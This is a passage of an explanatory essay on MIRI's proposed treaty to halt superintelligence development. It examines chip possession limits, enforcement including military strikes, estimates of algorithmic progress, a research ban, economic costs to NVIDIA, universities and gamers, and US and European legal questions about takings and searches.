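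The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that countries that refused to join would cause problems even if they never built a superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Talented researchers might move there, and companies there could undercut competitors that had to follow the rules. These countries could also keep improving algorithms, although one with few chips would probably need many years to overcome its disadvantage.

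The most serious problem is that members could lose confidence. If they learned about a secret project and weren't sure they could stop it, they might leave the treaty and join the race.

Containment could affect gamers in non-member countries first. About 24,000 RTX 5090s have the combined speed of 10,000 H100s, so a coalition that refused to sell H100s to a non-member but let it import unlimited gaming cards would leave a gap. The MIRI draft does not define an AI chip, so it is unclear whether it would close this gap.

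### Sabotage, seizure and airstrikes

If sanctions failed, Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions" against any country or group, inside or outside the treaty. These include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy hardware. Such actions would require credible evidence that the target was trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or was about to. An unregistered render farm wouldn't meet that test, and its own country's police would deal with it.

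Members could use force only as a last resort, and would have to keep it proportionate, explain it publicly and stop when the threat was gone. They couldn't use it to take territory or change a government. But any one member could act without the Executive Council's prior approval, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

The obvious objection is that threatening to bomb data centres makes war more likely. The draft itself refers to the "escalatory nature" of such actions. Members would promise not to treat them as acts of aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have promised this and might well retaliate.

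Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force against dangerous technology, whether or not a treaty mentions it. They cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules would make the threat clearer, and therefore a better deterrent, and harder to misuse. Yudkowsky was blunter in his 2023 article for *TIME*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

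If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accepting some risk of war to prevent it makes sense. But the historical examples are less reassuring than they seem. The strikes on Iran hit a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and an airstrike on a data centre in a country that has them would be far more dangerous. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop it.

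The evidence could also be wrong. A government might have only ambiguous intelligence about a hidden site, since satellites can't reliably find smaller sites or show what the chips at any site are doing. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Requiring the technical body to confirm the evidence before any military action would reduce the risk of a similar mistake, but the check would take time, and a large cluster could finish a banned run in hours.

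A threat of force is most credible against a large, visible data centre in a country that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is much less credible against the United States or China, which would be the countries most able to build a superintelligence. Under Article XV, a member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Neither the United States nor China could force the other to do this without risking a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips, but they leave this out of the draft.

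## How long a hardware limit would hold

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents restricts how fast an unmonitored owner can calculate, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each calculation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the computation needed to train a model of the same ability falls each year. If it falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now will take about 3.3 × 10²³ next year and 1.1 × 10²³ the year after.

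A fixed limit on chips therefore gets weaker every year. How quickly it weakens depends on a rate that nobody has measured well.

### Estimates from three times a year to sixty

Scher and colleagues use the lowest of the main estimates, about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its number of parameters (N) and its amount of training data (D) grow:

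**error = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ**

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the models' results. To capture progress, the researchers treated newer models as if their N and D were larger than they really were, by an amount that grew each year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so they could convert this growth into a saving in computation. The computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Their data covered only pre-training, the main first stage, and left out later improvements such as training a model to reason.

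Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of ability instead. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and gave each model a single capability number, C. They then assumed:

**C = k × log(training FLOP) + b**

Here k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differed in size but shared a training recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much computation. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, Llama 3.1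 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest figures. For each level of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the computation needed is falling. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most fell 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

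Each line runs through only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall about 244-million-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, gives this example. Its best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though the author says that guess might change from day to day.

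MIRI's figures measure how little computation developers need to match an existing model, which is easier than building a better one. Matching is easier partly because developers can use distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. But distillation requires a larger model to copy, and nobody has a superintelligence that could serve as one. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates are therefore more relevant to how soon a small owner could match today's models than to how soon anyone could build something far more dangerous.

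### From sixteen H100s to one gaming card

Suppose governments lowered the limit each year to keep the same abilities out of reach. The limit would shrink as fast as the computation needed for those abilities:

**limit after t years = 16 ÷ (yearly rate)ᵗ**

An RTX 4090 counts as a third of an H100, so the limit would have to fall 48-fold to reach a single card.

| Computation needed falls by | Source of the rate | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 2 years | Limit reaches one RTX 4090 after |
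|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | Epoch AI, low end | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 years |
| 3 times a year | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 years |
| 6 times a year | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 2.2 years |
| 10 times a year | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.7 years |
| 16 times a year | MIRI, median | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.4 years |
| 60 times a year | MIRI, weighted average | 0.27 | 0.004 | 11 months |

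If the limit fell by two-thirds each year, the university lab with exactly 16 H100s would exceed it as soon as it began to fall. The hobbyist with eight RTX 5090s would exceed it after 17 months, and the gamer with one RTX 5090 after about three years and four months. The slowest home computers in MIRI's comparison, which have a tenth of an H100's computing power, would exceed it after about four and a half years.

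The calculation assumes that progress will continue at its past rate and help small clusters as much as large ones, and that an illegal run would still take two years. It also counts only speed, but a gaming card's small memory would make it much less useful to a rule-breaker than the table implies.

A more important assumption is that governments need to keep the same abilities out of reach. The original limit stops people from quickly training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but anyone can already download models trained with more than that. The aim is to prevent much more capable models, and nobody knows how much computation those would take. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times MIRI's cap. If models trained with that much computation are safe, a government could leave the limit at 16 H100s until better methods had made up the 500-fold difference. That would take 5.7 years if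 methods improved threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold and 2.7 years at tenfold.

As Epoch AI points out, a threshold meant only to identify the leading developers would have to rise over time instead. A government therefore couldn't use one number for both purposes.

### Why the rate could be wrong

Algorithmic progress may be slower for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with an older design, the LSTM. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements it tests together cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly eight. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of this comes from the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models, which a training cap would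 stop.

However, those experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even one RTX 4090 could do about 2 × 10²² FLOP in two years at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The study supports the idea that small clusters gain less, but its experiments used far less compute than the machines a treaty would be meant to restrict could supply.

A halt could also slow progress by making experiments harder. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever ideas would never have worked out without cheaper computing, because researchers find them by trial and error. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. If nobody could do large runs, researchers would struggle to tell which ideas were worth keeping.

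Progress can also come in jumps, which would give governments less warning than a steady threefold decline each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. After another invention like that, 16 unmonitored H100s could do work that had previously taken 115. Inspectors might not learn of the invention until somebody had used it.

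Existing AI systems could also speed up the search for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much, but models have improved a good deal since then. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power than today's methods, in which case a hardware limit would be of little use from the start.

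A treaty would probably slow the average rate, since the past estimates come from years when developers were rapidly buying more chips. It would do less to prevent a single large jump.

### What the research ban would cover

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it because the alternative is to keep lowering the hardware limit until it covers home computers, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, an answer on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a ban on new models wouldn't be enough, because people could still study the existing ones and learn how to build more efficient systems.

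Article VIII of the draft would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over several sites and escape monitoring
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's technical body would class each project as "controlled", which could continue under supervision, or "banned". Member countries would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

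The last item on the list could affect gamers more than the possession limit does. The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs, so designing a successor to the RTX 5090 might count as restricted research. Scher and colleagues also say the ban might need to cover research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Gamers could keep their old cards but might wait a very long time for much faster ones, unless the unwritten annex on AI chips made an exception.

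The ban would work alongside the list of approved techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP. The list would cover model designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they could refuse the run and would also have evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Smaller runs would be exempt from the list but not from the ban, so a student who worked out on a gaming PC how to train chatbots with a tenth of the computation could still be breaking the law. The draft provides for a secure way to report such a discovery if it was accidental.

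An agency in each country would enforce the ban by keeping in touch with researchers and punishing violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

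One cited precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills. AI researchers put out of work by a treaty might need something similar.

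### Would a ban intrude less than lower chip limits?

A research ban would restrict far fewer people than a hardware limit that kept falling. The ban would directly affect perhaps tens of thousands of specialists who work on training algorithms, while the limit would eventually apply to everyone with a decent gaming card.

For those specialists, the ban would be much worse than having to declare some chips. They could lose their careers and have to answer questions from foreign officials. A ban on teaching and publishing also raises objections about free expression. It would also be hard to decide which work to ban, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train could do the same for a chatbot.

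The ban would also have to be very effective to make lowering the limit unnecessary. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the limit in the earlier calculation would still fall to one RTX 4090 in nine and a half years. To keep the limit above one card for 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 21% a year. MIRI expects that a halt may have to last for decades, so governments might eventually want to regulate home computers even if the ban partly succeeded.

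Enforcement would be hardest against small groups. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but concede that work on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A limit of 16 H100s wouldn't stop such work.

The case for a research ban therefore depends on how long the pause has to last. Governments could probably rely on a low initial limit for a pause of two or three years and accept some loss of margin. A hardware limit without a research ban would be very unlikely to hold for several decades.

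### Running models at home

A possession limit does much less to stop people running models than to stop them training new ones. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. They warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests than large ones, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

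More recent evidence for single cards is mostly informal. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would run a smaller, more efficient model that matches GLM-5.2, a very large open model that doesn't fit on the card. According to AI Engineer, he also said in a talk on the site that a 27-billion-parameter model running on an RTX 3090 from 2020 beats a 405-billion-parameter Llama model from a year and a half earlier. These are an enthusiast's opinions, but they fit the pattern Epoch AI measured.

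People with several cards can run larger open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap in ability is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about three months.

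Such models fit well within MIRI's limit. The 405-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 203 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which would fit on seven RTX 5090s, or about 3 H100-equivalents. The 37 cards that an owner could keep unmonitored have 1,184 GB of memory in total, enough to store a model with more than two trillion parameters at 4 bits, though it would run slowly.

Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year for leading models. This fall reflects competition between companies, better hardware and better algorithms, so it doesn't measure how quickly training gets cheaper. But it does mean that a fixed set of cards can do more useful work each year, even if its owner never trains a model.

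A possession limit would still restrict how many copies of a downloaded model one owner could run at once, and how long each could work on a problem. But governments couldn't use it to recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues warn that if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would need more invasive controls on inference as well as training. If the current lag holds, they might have only about four months between a company building such a model and somebody publishing an equally capable one.

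## What the restrictions would cost and who would pay

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would mostly affect organisations. Individuals would bear more of the burden if governments lowered the limit or required licences for single gaming cards. The table compares MIRI's limit with two stricter rules: a limit of one H100-equivalent, which governments would reach in about two and a half years if they cut MIRI's limit by two-thirds each year, and a licence for each gaming card above the US export threshold, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090.

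| Owners | Limit of 16 | Limit of 1 | Licence for each high-end card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Anyone with 38 RTX 5090s | Anyone with three RTX 5090s | About 1% of gaming PCs |
| Universities | Most campus clusters, a few labs | Many ordinary labs | Labs that use these cards |
| Studios and gaming cafés | Those with 38 RTX 5090s | Those with three RTX 5090s | Those with even one |
| Start-ups | Owners of more than 16 H100s | Owners of two H100s | Those that use these cards |
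| Cloud companies | Nearly all that rent out AI chips | The same | Those that rent out these cards |

### How many people own this much hardware

The online game shop Steam surveys its users' computers every month. In September 2026, it found an RTX 4090 in 0.65% of the computers surveyed and an RTX 5090 in 0.38% (Steam, 2026). A licensing office would therefore have to deal with about 103,000 cards for every 10 million such PCs. The survey covers only users who opt in, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*, and the September sample had an unusually large share of Chinese-language users. The language mix hardly affects the result, because the two cards' combined share was only slightly higher in August, at 1.10%.

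A licence rule based on memory instead of speed would affect far more people. About 7% of the surveyed PCs reported at least 24 GB of graphics memory. This figure may be wrong, because in November the share with 16 GB fell by nine percentage points without a matching change in the cards people owned, and TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug.

The Steam figures don't measure how many cards each person has, so they can't be used to directly test MIRI's claim that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. The claim is believable because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming cards used to be a much cheaper way to reach the limit. The 38 RTX 5090s needed would have cost $76,000 at launch, but would cost between $228,000 and $418,000 at the 2026 resale prices that Lautier reported.

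The evidence on universities is better. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four H100s are well within MIRI's limit, but even four RTX 4090s would exceed the limit of one H100-equivalent.

Whole universities own much more. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes typical campus clusters as having a few hundred data-centre-class GPUs. Two hundred A100s, the H100's predecessor, are equivalent to about 63 H100s, so such a cluster would need monitoring. Researchers already use these clusters remotely, by submitting jobs to a queue, and would notice little difference if the chips stayed where they were. They often test an idea on their own lab's machines first, then run it on the campus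 cluster. Most could keep doing this under MIRI's limit, but the limit of one would push many early experiments into supervised facilities too.

The available sales figures are too broad to show how many start-ups and studios the restrictions would affect. NVIDIA combines its sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses into one total, which leaves out studios that buy gaming cards from a shop. A possession limit wouldn't affect a start-up that only rents its chips.

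### Renting or owning 24 H100s

Price partly determines whether remote access is as good a substitute as MIRI thinks. Suppose a lab wants 24 H100s for three years but could keep only 16 of them unmonitored.

The chips would cost $750,000 at MIRI's 2025 price. The electricity to run them continuously would cost about $120,000, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server and an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

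Rental prices for AI chips differ between sources. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per H100 per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, one such company, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 that month. Renting 24 chips continuously for three years would cost $1.73 million at the lowest of these prices and $2.84 million at the highest.

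Few labs use their chips non-stop, and a lab that rents by the hour pays only for what it uses. The share of the time at which owning and renting cost the same is:

**break-even use = purchase price ÷ (full-time rent − full-time electricity)**

At the index price, the break-even level of use is $750,000 ÷ ($1,728,000 − $121,000), or about 47%. A lab that used its chips more than this would save money by buying them.

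MIRI's price for the chips may be out of date. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, mentions an offer of 3.4 million yuan for one H100 server. If the server has eight chips, 24 would cost about $1.46 million at seven yuan to the dollar, almost twice MIRI's price. The offer is useful as a high estimate, but it is a single quote from a country where US export rules make H100s scarce, and SMM warns that it doesn't represent the market.

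| Price of 24 H100s | Break-even at $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | 47% | 36% | 28% |
| $1,460,000 | 91% | 69% | 54% |

Renting is therefore a reasonable substitute for owning chips if a lab uses them occasionally, but it is expensive for a lab that keeps them busy, unless new H100s have risen a lot in price. The calculation leaves out cooling, repairs and staff, which make owning more expensive, and the resale value of the chips, which makes it cheaper.

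Owning chips also protects against rent increases. H100 rents rose 35% in 2026 and H200 rents 160%, according to data from the investment firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for newer chips can move quickly, with the B200's rising 4.7% and the B300's falling 5.7% in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

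A treaty could raise or lower the price of renting AI chips. A ban on large training runs would free many chips for other customers, but the United States and China could also limit how many new chips factories made.

Many academics couldn't switch to renting without a change in how they are funded. In the 2024 survey of researchers published in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), 85% of respondents had no monthly budget for cloud computing. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls public cloud services "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge academic research. Universities can sometimes provide computing for less. One in north-western China charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, compared with 1.92 on a commercial platform, though SMM notes that subsidies account for part of the difference.

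MIRI's draft offers a third option that avoids some of these costs. The lab could buy the 24 chips and pay a supervised data centre to host them. Its extra cost would then depend on the hosting fee, which a government could subsidise to encourage owners to cooperate.

### Work that needs a machine on the premises

For some work, remote access is a poor substitute at any price.

Datasets with sensitive or protected information are very hard to share between institutions, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*. A hospital that had to move its chips into another organisation's building might need new agreements with patients, regulators and insurers before it could use them again. A film studio might also hesitate to send an unreleased film off-site.

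Some uses need faster responses than a distant data centre can give. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and return. A game that runs at 120 frames a second draws a new frame every 8.3 milliseconds, so the picture would always be at least one frame behind the player. Many players would accept this, but a gaming café that charges for fast machines would lose much of what it sells. The delay would also be a problem for robots that have to react to people nearby.

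A studio with 10 terabytes of footage would need 22 hours to upload it at one gigabit per second. A research ship or a film crew in the desert may have no usable connection.

MIRI's limit would not affect most of this work, because it fits on a few cards. The exceptions are the café and some hospitals and studios. Under a limit of one H100-equivalent, the crew in the desert could take two RTX 5090s but not three.

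### Why the training cap would cost more

A limit on possessing chips might move them to a different building, but the training cap would end some of the computing they are used for, in the part of the industry that has most of the money.

In the quarter to July 2026, data centres accounted for $89 billion of NVIDIA's $96.2 billion in revenue. In the next quarter, NVIDIA took $107.6 billion from data centres out of $115.8 billion, or 93%. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of this, and other clouds and businesses bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Everything else NVIDIA sells, including gaming cards, brought in $8.2 billion. (Gaming cards probably make up a larger share of the computing power sold, because they give more speed per dollar.)

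NVIDIA doesn't report training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its data-centre revenue comes from training. But even if the cap reduced data-centre sales by only 8%, NVIDIA would lose more revenue than if it stopped selling gaming cards and everything else outside data centres.

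Companies could use some of the freed chips to run existing models. Rents are rising even for six-year-old A100s, so there seems to be plenty of unmet demand. This use would reduce losses more for cloud companies, which already have their chips, than for NVIDIA, which needs customers to keep buying new ones.

NVIDIA has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, Tom's Hardware reports, with $203 billion due in its next financial year. If a treaty cut its sales sharply, it would have to renegotiate these contracts or pay for parts it couldn't use, and memory makers would bear some of the loss. Lenders would also be at risk. Nebius, for example, has borrowed about $775 million against its GPUs and customer contracts. NVIDIA was until recently the world's most valuable company, so anyone whose pension fund tracks the stock market would probably lose something. Scher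 and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Whether governments would owe compensation is a legal question.

People would have to do without the general models that would have replaced today's, and this could be the largest loss. Developers could still make specialised systems, for instance in medicine.

### Competitors and countries that start behind

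A training cap would protect companies that had already trained a large model from competition. OpenAI could keep selling access to models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while a new company would be forbidden to train one, however hard it worked or however much money it raised.

Open-weight models would limit this advantage. A start-up could download one, use up to 10²³ FLOP to adapt it with the inspectors' approval, and sell the result. Since the best open models have trailed the leading closed ones by only about four months, customers would have decent alternatives. But open models would stop catching up unless a leading developer published its model.

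The possession limit would have a smaller effect in the same direction. Owners who had to move their chips would need a supervised building, and the hyperscalers already have many. Monitoring costs would be a heavier burden for a small cloud company with a few hundred chips, which might have to close or sell. That would reverse a recent trend. NVIDIA's sales to smaller clouds and other businesses grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers. Governments could reduce the damage by paying for the inspectors and requiring facilities to accept customers on equal terms.

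The effects on a country with little computing power would depend on whether it joined the treaty. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a non-member, even for its universities. A member could buy chips but might have too few to justify a supervised facility. In that case, its researchers would use machines abroad and pay in dollars, at prices set for much richer customers. A year's use of 24 H100s costs about $576,000 at the October index price, the same for a lab in Nairobi as for one in Boston.

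Poorer countries that joined a treaty would stop falling further behind the frontier, and they could still download existing open models for free. But sharing computers doesn't ensure that people without their own get to use them. Researchers at any US university can apply for time on national machines, yet those at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. A treaty that promised poorer countries access would probably have to reserve time for them and pay for training and support.

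### Setting the losses against the risk

MIRI's reply, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that such losses are small beside extinction.

About 60 million people die each year. As a rough illustration, suppose that the models forbidden by the training cap would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. Over a 20-year halt, 120 million people would die whom the models would have saved. In a world of eight billion people, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points to save the same expected number of lives.

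Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a halt to remove most of it should therefore accept the cap, even on this generous estimate of AI's potential health benefits, but someone who puts the risk at 1% should refuse it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the cap. A shorter halt would delay any health benefits less but also leave less time to make AI safe.

The possession limit needs a separate calculation because its costs are much lower. If it cost 100,000 owners $50,000 each (both figures are invented), the total would be $5 billion. If each life is valued at $1 million, even a reduction of less than one in a million in the chance of extinction would justify that cost. Supporters can reasonably call this cheap insurance. But nobody can estimate so small a probability, and searching for small owners could create other dangers, such as officials abusing their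 powers.

It would be more useful to compare the limit of 16 with a higher one, such as the 160 H100s that would match the EU's training threshold. Governments would need to know how many studios, labs and cafés fall between the two limits, and could find out by requiring owners to report their chips for a year before any chips are moved.

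## Property, privacy and the right to compute

A government that wanted to move an animation studio's graphics cards, inspect its machine room or stop it training a model would have to satisfy the courts. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects the studio's property, the Fourth limits searches and the First protects speech. A treaty wouldn't remove these protections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and the Court has since treated the point as settled.

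### Would owners be paid for chips they had to move?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a possible route to centralising chips in the United States.

The closest Supreme Court case is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal programme that kept raisin prices up by making growers hand over part of their crop in some years. The Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers were entitled to a share of any profit from the surrendered raisins. It also held that the Constitution protects movable goods from physical seizure just as it protects land.

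If officials took a render farm's 100 RTX 4090s and installed them in a supervised data centre, the government could argue that the farm still owned the cards and could use them remotely, whereas the growers in Horne v. Department of Agriculture had lost their raisins for good. The farm could reply that it had lost possession of the cards and the power to keep others away from them. No court has decided a case quite like this, but the farm would have a good claim.

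The government could weaken a claim that it had taken owners' property by letting them choose what to do with their chips. Maryland banned devices that make guns fire faster, and people who owned them had to get rid of them. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court found no taking, because the state hadn't made owners hand the devices to it or to anyone else. A law that banned unmonitored clusters, but let owners decide whether to sell their chips or place them in a data centre, would be more like Maryland's ban.

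The farm could still argue that the regulation went too far. Under *Penn Central* (1978), courts weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action. A farm that could sell its cards or use them remotely would probably lose. The Supreme Court has also warned that owners of commercial goods should be aware that new regulation might make their goods worthless.

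The government might have to compensate a render farm for taking its cards but owe OpenAI nothing for a training cap, even though the cap would cost far more. This is because the cap would restrict how OpenAI uses its chips without taking them. An owner who won a claim would normally get only the market value of the hardware, so a gaming café would be paid for its cards but not for the customers it lost.

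In an emergency, the government might not have to pay owners. The Supreme Court refused compensation in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) for oil facilities that the US Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Supporters of a halt could argue that superintelligence is at least as dangerous as an invading army. That reasoning would be hard to extend to a programme that gave owners 120 days to comply and then lasted for decades.

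Monitoring raises the separate question of whether requiring owners to admit inspectors takes their property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said governments may require reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. Resident inspectors at a licensed data centre would probably fit this exception.

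European owners have somewhat weaker protection. The European Convention on Human Rights distinguishes between depriving people of their possessions and controlling how they use them. Both need a basis in law and a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, but only deprivation normally requires compensation. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid owners for the guns they surrendered but didn't pay dealers for lost trade. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a firearms distributor's complaint about this in 2000. If a render farm kept legal ownership of its cards, a restriction on them would probably count as control of use, so a government might owe the farm little or nothing.

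### Heat, electricity and the home

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal agents had carried out a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and found unusual heat from lamps for growing marijuana. Under the ruling, the government normally needs a warrant if it uses a device that is "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise learn only by going in.

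A hobbyist's eight RTX 5090 gaming cards would produce up to 4.6 kilowatts of heat. Police could scan a street for warm garages, but under *Kyllo* they would need a warrant. That protection may weaken because people can now buy thermal cameras that plug into a phone. It also applies mainly to homes. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed regulators to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, so satellite searches for data centres are probably legal.

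A government could look at electricity records instead. The city-owned electricity utility in Naperville, Illinois, fitted homes with meters that recorded usage every 15 minutes. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that collecting these readings was a search because they reveal what happens inside a home. But it found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. The court said its conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or gave the police easy access.

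A programme that used the same readings to find undeclared chips would lose that justification, because its purpose would be to catch violators. Officials might instead get the readings from a private electricity company, since courts have traditionally let the government obtain business records without a warrant. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to a week of mobile-phone location records. Chips that reported their location and hourly activity would raise much the same problem.

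Inspectors who want to enter a home without consent also need a warrant, under *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), though a judge can approve routine inspections of a whole area without evidence against each household. Most businesses have similar protection. The exceptions are "closely regulated" industries, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Large AI data centres might become a fifth, but animation studios with many graphics cards probably wouldn't.

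These rules could slow the draft treaty's challenge inspections, which are supposed to begin within 24 hours of approval. The United States faced the same problem when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate insisted that the government get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection an owner refused. Congress also let the president refuse inspections that might threaten national security. Either condition would make MIRI's inspections much less reliable.

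A purchase register would be easier to defend in court. In *Patel*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels could not first object to a neutral decision-maker. The ruling left the requirement to keep registers in place. American pharmacies must already check identification and keep a logbook when they sell cold medicines that can be made into methamphetamine. Congress could probably require something like Micro Center's form for an RTX 5090, provided shops could challenge demands to see the records.

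### Is training a model a form of speech?

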